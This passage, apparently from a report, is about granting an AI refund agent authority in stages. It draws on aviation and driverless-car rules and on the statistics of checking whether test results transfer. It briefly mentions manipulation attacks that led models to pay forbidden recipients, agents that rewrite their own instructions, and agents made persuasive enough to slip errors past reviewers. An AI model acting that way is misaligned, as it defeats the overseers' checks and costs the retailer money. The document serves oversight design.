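A canary is a form of capped release, and someone must have explicit authority to stop it. If the canary fails, the team restores the previous version. Lonkar warns that this rollback restores only the agent's configuration and does not undo the agent's external actions. It would not reverse refunds already paid, so the retailer should decide before the release how it would try to repair each kind of error, for example by cancelling a pending payment or correcting a customer's record. The cap is the main protection against payments that the retailer cannot recover.

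The agent must also stay unchanged during the canary. If it learns from its cases and rewrites its own instructions, the version paying refunds on Friday may differ from the one that passed the audit on Monday. Lonkar would treat each new version as a new candidate, or require a separate justification for letting the agent learn as it works.

Nobody has yet tested the scheme on a real agent. Lonkar ran a simulation in which an automatic scorer rated changes too highly, by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest bias, a rule that relied on the scorer's ratings without checking them for bias accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. Lonkar's rule accepted no harmful changes, because it first measures the scorer's bias by comparing its ratings with a more trusted form of review.

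That protection needs a lot of data. With 5,000 cases for the audit and another 5,000 for measuring the scorer's bias, the rule accepted only 53% to 76% of the good changes. It accepted all of them with 20,000 cases for each, which would be four months of the retailer's claims. If clerks did the trusted review at $4 a case, their reviews alone would cost $80,000. A small retailer could more reasonably keep the four states and use a simpler test.

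### Twin-engine aircraft

Aviation regulators have released authority in steps for decades. A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine far from any airport could have to fly on the other one for hours, so US rules normally keep these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at single-engine speed. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed exceptions of 75 minutes in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The 2007 rule added standards for approvals beyond 180 minutes.

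The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the engine shutdown rate that an aircraft type must meet for each distance. A separate rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, sets the rate above which an airline already flying these routes must review its operations. Both rates are 12-month averages per 1,000 engine hours.

| Longest permitted time from an airport | Highest rate for approving the aircraft | Rate above which the airline must hold a review |
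|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out a special 207-minute allowance in the North Pacific, which uses the 180-minute rates.

The engine shutdown rate allowed for approval falls by a larger factor than the allowed distance from an airport grows. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine left running alone has about a one in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour flight to an airport. At 0.02, the chance during a three-hour flight is about one in 17,000. The first engine is also less likely to stop. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both falls from about one in 100 million per hour of flight to one in 400 million.

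Independence is a strong assumption, because one careless mechanic could damage both engines. The airline rule therefore restricts work on both engines during the same maintenance visit. If the airline cannot avoid it, a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must supervise, and someone must then test the result. The retailer should be equally wary of using the same model to pay refunds and to check them.

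Under the main route to approval, an aircraft type's engines must have run for at least 250,000 hours in service, a requirement that still appeared in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations in September 2026. Experience on other aircraft can replace some of those hours, but a significant portion must come from the aircraft type itself. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 250,000 hours would produce only five shutdowns, and the true rate could plausibly be twice as high. The FAA therefore also examines the cause of each shutdown and generally requires a correction.

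Even after the aircraft is approved, an airline must show that it can operate and maintain the aircraft to the required standard before flying it on these routes. Similarly, a model's good record at another company would not show that the retailer's instructions, payment system and staff are adequate.

The permitted distance also depends on how long the equipment needed after a failure can last. Flying time to an airport must be at least 15 minutes shorter than the time limit of the shortest-lasting system, typically cargo fire suppression, according to an article reproduced by AeroSavvy (2015). For the retailer, the matching limit would be how long it has to cancel a payment. If the bank allows 24 hours and clerks take three days to review refunds, they will find most of the errors too late to reverse them.

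In aviation, reliability improved while the regulator extended its limits. According to the FAA, these flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to less than half those of the 1980s. But engines were already improving, and nobody ran a comparison without the stepwise approvals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the limits caused.

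Engines differ from AI agents in several ways that limit the comparison. An engine does much the same work 60 minutes from an airport as it does 180 minutes away, so its shutdown rate on shorter routes is good evidence for longer ones. Rate transfer is plausible here because the consequences change much more than the task. Raising an agent's refund limit from $50 to $250 is somewhat similar, but moving it from tickets to refunds is not, because the task changes. Agents may also deal with customers who try to deceive them, a problem engines don't have.

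The shutdown of one engine is usually a warning, because the aircraft can land on the other. The crew notices at once, and the airline must report it within 96 hours. A wrong refund is already a loss, and it may stay hidden for weeks. The closest thing the retailer has to a safe engine shutdown is an attempt that the external check blocks, which is another reason to keep the check.

A manufacturer can also get approval faster by replacing most or all of the service experience with design analysis, long engine tests and flights with one engine shut down. This works because engineers know a great deal about why engines stop. They cannot yet inspect a language model and predict its refund errors with similar confidence, so the retailer has more reason to insist on live experience.

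### California's driverless cars

California makes companies test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy them. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that new rules from April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Companies must also submit a structured safety case, an argument with evidence that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe.

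This is close to rule transfer, because the stages stay the same and heavy vehicles, which can do more harm, need ten times the mileage. Both figures are below the million miles Bishop suggested for comparing crashes, and far below the 275 million needed to compare deaths. The mileage can reveal frequent problems, but most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case.

The public records are better evidence of activity than of safety. As of October 23, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles listed 26 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* gives an older count of 31 companies at that stage, six with approval for driverless testing and three that could operate commercially. These numbers are not pass rates, because some companies may not have applied for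 the later stages.

Test vehicles covered over 9 million miles in the 12 months to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The department also publishes when safety drivers took control. Movemnt notes that companies do not have to report tests in simulation, on private roads or in other states. None of these figures shows whether vehicles that performed well with a safety driver later performed well without one. The mileage rules are also too new to have a track record.

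California has also moved a company back a stage. In October 2023, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, about three weeks after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. A retailer could similarly have clerks approve a failing agent's refunds again without shutting the agent down.

The retailer has an advantage over a car company because it can cap a refund at $50, while nobody can cap the harm from a crash.

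### Guidance in Singapore and live testing in the UK

Governments have begun to apply similar ideas to AI. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing lets selected financial firms try AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support.

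Both support the general approach of limited, monitored release, but neither sets a failure rate that would qualify a refund agent for a higher limit. The retailer would still have to choose one.

### Deciding when to withdraw authority

The manager should choose the conditions for demotion before releasing authority to the agent, because they may be tempted to explain away an error once the agent is saving money. The response to an error can depend on what went wrong.

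| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The payment system blocks an attempt to pay an account unconnected with the order | Stop the agent's payments until someone finds the cause |
| Clerks find three or more errors in a weekly check of 200 refunds | Return to a clerk's approval for every refund |
| Clerks catch fewer than 90% of planted errors | Keep the current limits, but do not raise them until the checks improve |
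| The retailer adds a new kind of claim or data source | Use shadow running for the affected claims |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Return to the first cap after fresh tests |

The weekly check, which costs $800, is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the agent gets one refund in 500 wrong, three or more errors will appear in a random sample of 200 about once every two and a half years. If its error rate rises to one in 50, the check has a 76% chance of detecting the change in the first week and a 94% chance within two. At that rate and 200 refunds a day, the agent would make about 28 errors a week, so the manager may want a stricter trigger if refunds can be large.

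An agent should sometimes lose authority because evidence about its performance is missing, even if nobody has found an error. In their survey of service-operations agents, Zhao and colleagues recommend returning an agent to shadow running if its unsupported actions increase or the coverage of the monitoring data changes. The agent stays in shadow running until replay and canary tests support its authority again. If the warehouse's return records stopped updating, for example, the agent's measured error rate might fall simply because clerks could no longer see that items were missing.

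In aviation, crossing a limit does not automatically end an approval. An airline has 30 days to report on its investigation and any necessary corrections, though the FAA can withdraw an aircraft's approval if its engines become too unreliable. The 30 days give experts time to study an event that is rare and seldom causes an accident by itself. A refund agent could make thousands of payments in that time, so the retailer should stop or restrict it before investigating.

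Demoting the agent also requires people ready to take over its work. If the agent pays 200 refunds a day, clerks would have to check 200 more claims a day, at a cost of $800. A manager who no longer has enough clerks will be reluctant to demote the agent, however clear the trigger is.

### Results that arrive late

Suppose some errors surface only when a customer who has already been refunded also disputes the original purchase with their bank. If these disputes can take 60 days to reach the retailer, an agent paying 200 refunds a day will have paid 12,000 refunds before the first day's results are complete. At $50 each, that is up to $600,000, or 120 times the first cap.

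The early figures will also understate the dispute rate. Suppose 1% of refunds eventually lead to a dispute, and the disputes arrive evenly over the 60 days. After 30 days, the agent has paid 6,000 refunds, which are 15 days old on average. About a quarter of their disputes have arrived, so the dispute rate looks like 0.25%. After 60 days, it looks like 0.5%. The manager might think the agent is getting worse when its true rate has been 1% all along.

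To avoid this, the manager should calculate the dispute rate only from refunds that are at least 60 days old, and cap the total value of newer refunds. A $5,000 cap would allow 100 refunds every 60 days, or fewer than two a day. That limit is safe but hardly useful to a retailer with 10,000 claims a month.

If clerks checked refunds sooner, finishing each day's by the end of the next day, no more than about 400 would be unchecked at any time, together worth up to $20,000. Checking every refund after payment takes as much work as approving it beforehand, so the manager would want to switch to checking a sample once the early results look good.

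The late results can then show what share of errors the clerks miss. If the clerks find eight errors in the first 1,000 refunds and disputes later reveal two more, the clerks found 80% of the known errors. The manager can use that rate to adjust later counts, as with planted errors. This still leaves out errors that neither clerks nor customers report.

### Replacing the model

A new model should start again at the first cap, because the old model's clean refunds are not evidence about the new one's decisions. When Uchibeke's test replayed contestants' full conversations without the check, 73 attempts led at least one of the 14 models to pay a forbidden recipient. Of those, 33 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five. A new model may therefore resist every attempt that worked on the old one and still be vulnerable to others.

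The retailer can still use its evidence about the payment check, because the check works the same way. It can also replay the old claims, and the manager can keep the same stages and triggers. While the new model starts with 100 small refunds, the old one can keep handling the rest.

This restart would take eight months if the retailer waited 60 days for complete results after each of the four stages, and the supplier may release another model before then. The manager could keep a proven model for longer instead of adopting every new one, or rely more on next-day checks and accept some extra risk. The contract should specify whether the supplier can change or retire a model without notice. If the old model is no longer available, the retailer cannot roll back to it and will need clerks to take over.

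Repeated replacements can also make an agent worse without any single one failing its test. Suppose each new model may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last. After five replacements, accuracy could have fallen by five points. Lonkar avoids this by comparing every candidate with the same fixed reference version. If the team later replaces the reference, it must test the new reference against the old one, and the permitted losses add up:

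largest permitted loss = ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

Here ε is how much worse the current version may be than the current reference, and each ρ is the loss allowed when the team changed the reference. If ε and each ρ are one point and the team has changed the reference three times, the agent could be four points less accurate than the original. The losses can be added together only if the test cases still represent the same kind of work, so the manager cannot add them if the retailer has moved from $50 refunds to $5,000 refunds in the meantime.

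## Designing a study that measures transfer directly

No published study appears to have tracked AI agents from a promotion test on low-stakes work to later failures on high-stakes work. A few studies come close enough to show what such a study would need, and the retailer could collect much of the data during a capped release.

### The closest existing studies

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It tested 32 AI methods for trading cryptocurrency on market data from 2025. The best methods of each type moved on to paper trading from June to September 2026, placing orders on an exchange with simulated money. The best of those then traded with real money for four weeks.

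Fourteen methods have results from both of the first two stages, and their ranking by return changed a great deal. All eight machine-learning methods made money in the 2025 test, but six of them lost money in paper trading. The other six methods, most of which use language models, lost money in the test and made money in paper trading. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the two sets of returns is about −0.48 (1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other). With only 14 methods, a correlation this far from zero would occur about one time in twelve even if the rankings were unrelated. The reversal may therefore be luck, but there is no sign that the ranking carried over.

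The change in the market probably explains most of the difference. Bitcoin fell 7.6% in 2025 and rose 30.4% during the paper trading. Yu and colleagues also ran a historical simulation that seems to cover the same months as the paper trading, and the two sets of returns have a rank correlation of 0.96. So the ranking stayed much the same when trading moved from a simulation to an exchange, but not when market conditions changed. The retailer could have the same problem if it tested agents on June's claims and released one in January, when people return Christmas presents.

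The real-money stage can't show whether paper trading predicts real results in general, because only the top four or five methods reached it and nobody knows how the rest would have done. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers far more agents, some trading real money and some simulated money, but does not compare the same agent under both conditions.

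Customer service provides better evidence on ranking. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of an agent at Nubank, a Brazilian bank, with an older baseline. Versions that failed fewer offline tests generally had more satisfied customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of the same agent. The simulation ranked five of the six pairs of versions correctly, but a random order would do at least as well one time in six. Failure scores differed by up to 12 percentage points between simulated and real conversations.

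Results on hidden test cases also suggest that rankings carry over better than rates. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), which covers 21 engineering and scientific tasks, choosing the attempt with the best score on visible evidence captured 52% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. But the visible scores averaged 17.6 points higher than the hidden ones. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for 20 planning entries and −0.13 for 13 execution entries. The second figure is compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45, so it is too imprecise to show whether the execution rankings carried over.

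None of these studies compares low-stakes work with high-stakes work. Failures on the hidden test cases harmed nobody, and Nubank's offline and live results come from the same service.

### What to record

Each row of data in a direct study should describe one agent version on one task. A change to the model, instructions or tools starts a new version.

| What to record | Example for the refund agent |
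|---|---|
| Criterion score, with the number of cases | 4 errors in 1,000 tickets, from a reviewer who caught 90% of planted errors |
| Number of attempts | Passed on the third set of tickets |
| Stakes | $50 a refund, paid by the retailer, hard to recover, up to 60 days to notice |
| Supervision | Pays alone, and a clerk checks 200 refunds a week |
| Outcomes | 3,900 refunds, 23 wrong, $1,150 lost, 2 payments blocked |

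The study should use the same score the organisation used to decide on promotion, such as the correction rate in *The Digital Apprentice*. It should keep this score for every agent that took the test, including those that failed.

The number of attempts matters because when an agent passes by luck, its error rate can seem not to transfer. Suppose 20 agents each get 1% of tickets wrong, and the retailer promotes any that complete 100 tickets without an error. About seven will pass. If those seven then get 1% of refunds wrong, their error rate will seem to have risen from zero to 1%, although it hasn't changed. The retailer can avoid this by measuring the ticket error rate again, on new tickets, after deciding which agents to promote.

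### A separate measure for each kind of transfer

A study can measure rate transfer by dividing the agent's failure rate on high-stakes work by its failure rate on low-stakes work. An agent that gets 0.2% of tickets and 0.6% of refunds wrong has a ratio of 3. The manager should decide beforehand what range around 1 counts as transfer, such as 0.5 to 2.

Testing whether a criterion's ranking of agents carries over to high-stakes work requires many agents. The study would calculate the rank correlation between the agents' scores on the criterion and their failure rates on high-stakes work. Patel and colleagues call this kind of correlation an agent test's predictive validity, and suggest ranking agents partly on how well their scores hold up outside the original test. They would drop their concern about current leaderboards if correlations generally reached 0.85. A retailer could find a much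 weaker correlation useful for deciding which agent to try first.

Rule transfer concerns decisions, so the manager measures it by what those decisions cost. The total includes the losses from agents the rule promoted and the cost of supervising those it rejected. The manager then compares this total with the total under simpler policies, such as promoting every agent or none.

Meta has already run a similar study on changes to a chat assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) used offline tests to predict whether each new version would make people use the assistant more or less than the current version. They settled on their method first, then compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later experiments on real users. A raw score from the offline tests predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while predictions from scores adjusted using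 earlier experiments never did. The adjusted predictions scored 81.1% on a measure that combines how many predictions were right with how many real effects they caught, compared with 34.3% for the raw score.

Li and colleagues chose their analysis method after the experiments ended, and the predictions worked less well when the two versions had similar capabilities. More use of a chat assistant is also a very different outcome from a wrong refund. The retailer can still copy the most important step by writing down what each ticket score predicts about refunds before the agent pays any.

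### How promotion hides the evidence

The main obstacle is that organisations see high-stakes results only from the agents they promoted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, which learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers who tested lending algorithms only on approved applicants got misleading estimates of the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

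The table shows how this could happen to the retailer, which has tested ten agents on tickets and promotes any that make no more than four errors per 1,000. The last column includes refund results that the retailer would not normally see, because six of the agents never handle refunds.

| Agent | Errors per 1,000 tickets | Promoted? | Errors per 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 8 |
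| B | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| C | 3 | Yes | 10 |
| D | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| E | 5 | No | 20 |
| F | 6 | No | 14 |
| G | 7 | No | 17 |
| H | 8 | No | 35 |
| I | 9 | No | 26 |
| J | 10 | No | 30 |

Across all ten agents, the rank correlation is 0.87, so ticket results predict very well which agents do better on refunds. But the retailer sees refund results only for A to D, where the correlation is zero. The manager might conclude that the ticket test is useless and stop using it, even though the rejected agents would have made more than three times as many errors on average.

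The full table also shows whether the limit of four errors was right, which depends on what a wrong refund costs. On average, the promoted agents get 7 in 1,000 refunds wrong, and the rejected agents about 24. If a wrong refund costs $50, the average loss per refund is 35 cents for the promoted agents and $1.18 for the rejected ones. Both are well below the $4 cost of a clerk's check, so on cost alone the retailer could have promoted all ten. At $500, the losses are $3.50 and $11.83, and the limit is about right. At $5,000, even the promoted agents lose $35 per refund, and the retailer should keep checking every refund.

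### What personnel selection can teach

Employers have the same problem when they want to know whether a hiring test works, because they can measure job performance only for the people they hired. If those people all had high scores, the correlation between score and performance will usually look weaker than it would among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they have a standard correction for it:

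corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. When r is 0.3, the corrected correlation is 0.53 if U is 2 and 0.33 if U is 1.1.

A wrong guess at U can therefore make a test look much better than it is. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier researchers had often corrected too much, and that common selection methods were still useful but predicted performance considerably less well than previously thought. *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* supports correcting when the necessary data exist, but notes that studies often lack information about the applicants. The retailer can avoid this gap by keeping the scores of rejected agents.

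Even with those scores, the correction would not help in the ten-agent example, because the correlation among A to D is zero and the formula leaves zero unchanged. The formula assumes the relationship is equally strong at every score, but here the ticket test separates good agents from bad ones without separating the good ones from each other. It is better to find out how the rejected agents would have done.

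### Three ways to learn about rejected agents

The cheapest way is to run the six rejected agents in shadow. If each one disagrees with the clerk on 5% of 3,900 live claims, a second clerk would review 195 claims per agent at $4 each, for a total of about $4,700. The retailer should also run the promoted agents in shadow on the same claims. Comparing their shadow results with their live ones would give the manager some idea of how far to trust the rejected agents' shadow results.

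A second method is to draw lots among agents close to the limit. The manager might take the four agents with three to six errors, C to F, and choose two at random to pay 500 refunds of up to $50 each. Each agent could lose at most $25,000, but the expected cost is far lower, since even E would make about ten wrong refunds, worth at most $500. Because chance decides which agents go live, the manager's hunches cannot affect the result, and each chosen agent can count twice in the analysis to stand in for one that lost the draw. However, four agents are too few for a reliable answer, and the method doesn't test G to J, which the retailer would be unwise to trust with real money.

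The third method, regression discontinuity, compares what happens just above and just below the limit. Agents D and E are almost equally good on tickets, but D pays refunds alone while clerks still approve E's. With many such agents, a sudden difference in losses at the limit would be the effect of removing approval. Barton and colleagues used this method on trading agents that saw a list of the three assets whose prices had risen most. The agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list (interval 1.49 to 2.06). The two assets were in similar market conditions, so the list probably caused the difference.

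Regression discontinuity adds no risk, because it uses decisions the retailer has already made. But it can show only whether the limit is in a sensible place, not how E would perform without a clerk. It also fails if staff retest agents that just miss the limit until they pass, because the agents that barely pass would then include some that got lucky on a retest.

### How many tasks and agents the study needs

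To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. For rates of 0.2% and 0.6%, the formula gives about 3,900 independent tasks per group, with about 8 failures expected in one group and 23 in the other.

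The retailer handles 3,900 refund claims in 12 days, while a shop with 500 claims a month would need almost eight months. At the higher failure rate, the wrong refunds would cost about $1,200 if each is worth $50, and about $117,000 if each is worth $5,000. This may be one reason direct evidence on very expensive work is so scarce.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.3% takes about 39,000 tasks per group. More tasks are also needed when failures share a cause. If claims come in batches of 20 and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the retailer needs 2.9 times as many tasks, or about 11,300 per group instead of 3,900.

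Failing to find a difference does not show that the rates are the same. If the true rate is 0.2% on both kinds of task, testing 3,900 of each would only narrow the ratio of the two rates to between about 0.4 and 2.7. Showing that the ratio lies between 0.5 and 2 would take about 22,000 of each, which is still feasible for the retailer.

Ranking transfer is harder to measure because each agent counts only once, however many refunds it handles. It takes about 30 agents to detect a correlation of 0.5 and about 85 to detect one of 0.3. A retailer that tries four new agent versions a year would need more than seven years to reach 30.

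### Pooling records across companies

Ten similar retailers could test 30 versions in nine months. Pooling their results would also reveal more about rejected agents, because companies set different limits. If several retailers buy the same refund agent from a supplier, one may have it on probation while another lets it pay refunds alone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes the same point about people, such as a loan applicant whom one lender refuses and another might accept.

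Agents built on the same model would share its weaknesses, so ten of their records would not be ten independent pieces of evidence. The analysis should therefore group agents by model. It should also compare agents within each company before combining the results, because a company with easy claims and careful staff could otherwise make its chosen agents look better than they are.

Many companies have few records to pool yet. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a set of test tasks and expected answers, relying instead on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. AI developers could not easily collect the records for them. Anthropic, for example, reports that it cannot reliably tell which of the requests it receives belong to the same agent session.

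The companies would have to agree on at least four definitions:

- **A task** is one customer's claim from the first message to the final decision, however many steps it takes.
- **A failure** is a payment or refusal that breaks the written policy, as judged by someone who doesn't know the agent's score. The record should include its cost and who bore it.
- **A promotion** is any change that lets the agent do something consequential it could not do before. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a definition like this, which covers a higher payment limit as well as the removal of an approval step.
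- **The follow-up period** is the same for everyone, such as 60 days. A company that stopped counting after a week would seem to have safer agents.

A company whose agent lost a lot of money may prefer not to contribute, which would again hide failures. The group should therefore require members to register each agent before deploying it.

### When improving the score makes things worse

Pooled records might show that agents with lower correction rates make fewer wrong refunds, but that would not mean that lowering an agent's correction rate prevents wrong refunds. Medical researchers learned this through serious mistakes with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

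People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, without good evidence that this prevented deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea in the late 1980s. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports on the part of the trial in which 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. A second trial with another drug also ended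 early because of deaths.

The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs had harmful effects that a count of extra beats could not reveal. An agent's correction rate could mislead in the same way. If the retailer's developers lowered it by making the agent explain its decisions more persuasively, clerks would leave more proposals uncorrected, including some that were wrong. The agent would then be promoted because its decisions had become harder to check.

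A study that compares different agents at one moment would miss this. The retailer should also record what its developers did to improve each score, and check whether agents whose scores improved then made fewer wrong refunds. Li and colleagues' comparisons are useful here because each tests whether a change in the offline score predicted a change in real use.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied. The retailer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a good or bad result on one kind of refund applies to all of them.

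### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) developed a theory of when an experimental result applies to a new population. They call a result transportable if researchers can use the original experiment and observations of the new population to work out what the result would be there. To decide whether a result is transportable, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations differ.

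In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common each type of case is. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every type z

For the retailer, x is letting the agent decide, y is a wrong refund, and z is the type of claim. The word "do" means the retailer deliberately hands claims to the agent, as in an experiment. The star marks the new setting. The manager takes the agent's error rate on each type of claim from the trial and weights it by how common that type will be in the new work.

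Suppose 90% of claims in a trial of $50 refunds are routine, and the agent gets 0.2% of these wrong. The other 10% involve a dispute, and it gets 3% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.48%. If 60% of $5,000 claims involve a dispute, the formula predicts an error rate of 1.88%, almost four times as high, even though the agent is no worse at either type.

This prediction assumes that the agent's error rate on each type of claim is the same in both settings. The assumption fails if people forge better receipts for $5,000 than for $50, or if the agent acts differently when more money is involved, as some models did in the stakes experiments. It can also fail if the agent changes which claims arrive. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision rules that change the population they apply to. The retailer's rule might do this if word spread that nobody checks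 claims under $50.

The formula also requires results from the old setting for every type of claim that appears in the new one. It could help the retailer move from $50 refunds to $250 refunds, because the types of claim are largely the same. It would be almost no help in moving from tickets to refunds, because no ticket involves a disputed return.

The retailer can test the assumption by recording the predicted error rate of 1.88% before a capped release and comparing it with the actual rate. If the agent gets about 1.9% of the $5,000 refunds wrong, the mix of claims explains the rise, and the manager has some reason to use the method for the next increase. If it gets 6% wrong, something other than the mix of claims has also changed.

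### Results that would count for and against transfer

The retailer should choose its thresholds before seeing any high-stakes results. The table uses the thresholds from the refund example, and "interval" means a 95% confidence interval.

| Kind of transfer | Counts for it | Counts against it | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | The ratio of failure rates has an interval entirely between 0.5 and 2, for most agents | The interval is entirely above 2 or below 0.5 | An interval from 0.4 to 2.7 |
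| Rate, after adjusting for the mix of claims | The failure rate matches the prediction written down beforehand | The failure rate on the same type of claim is clearly different at higher stakes | A match on a trial with only one or two failures |
| Ranking | The rank correlation has an interval entirely above 0.5, with rejected agents included | The interval is close to zero on both sides, or entirely below it | No correlation among promoted agents alone |
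| Rule | On new tasks, promoted agents cost less than the supervision they replace, and rejected agents would have cost more | Promoted agents cost more than supervision, or choosing agents at random would have done as well | Low losses while an outside check was blocking the agent's worst payments |
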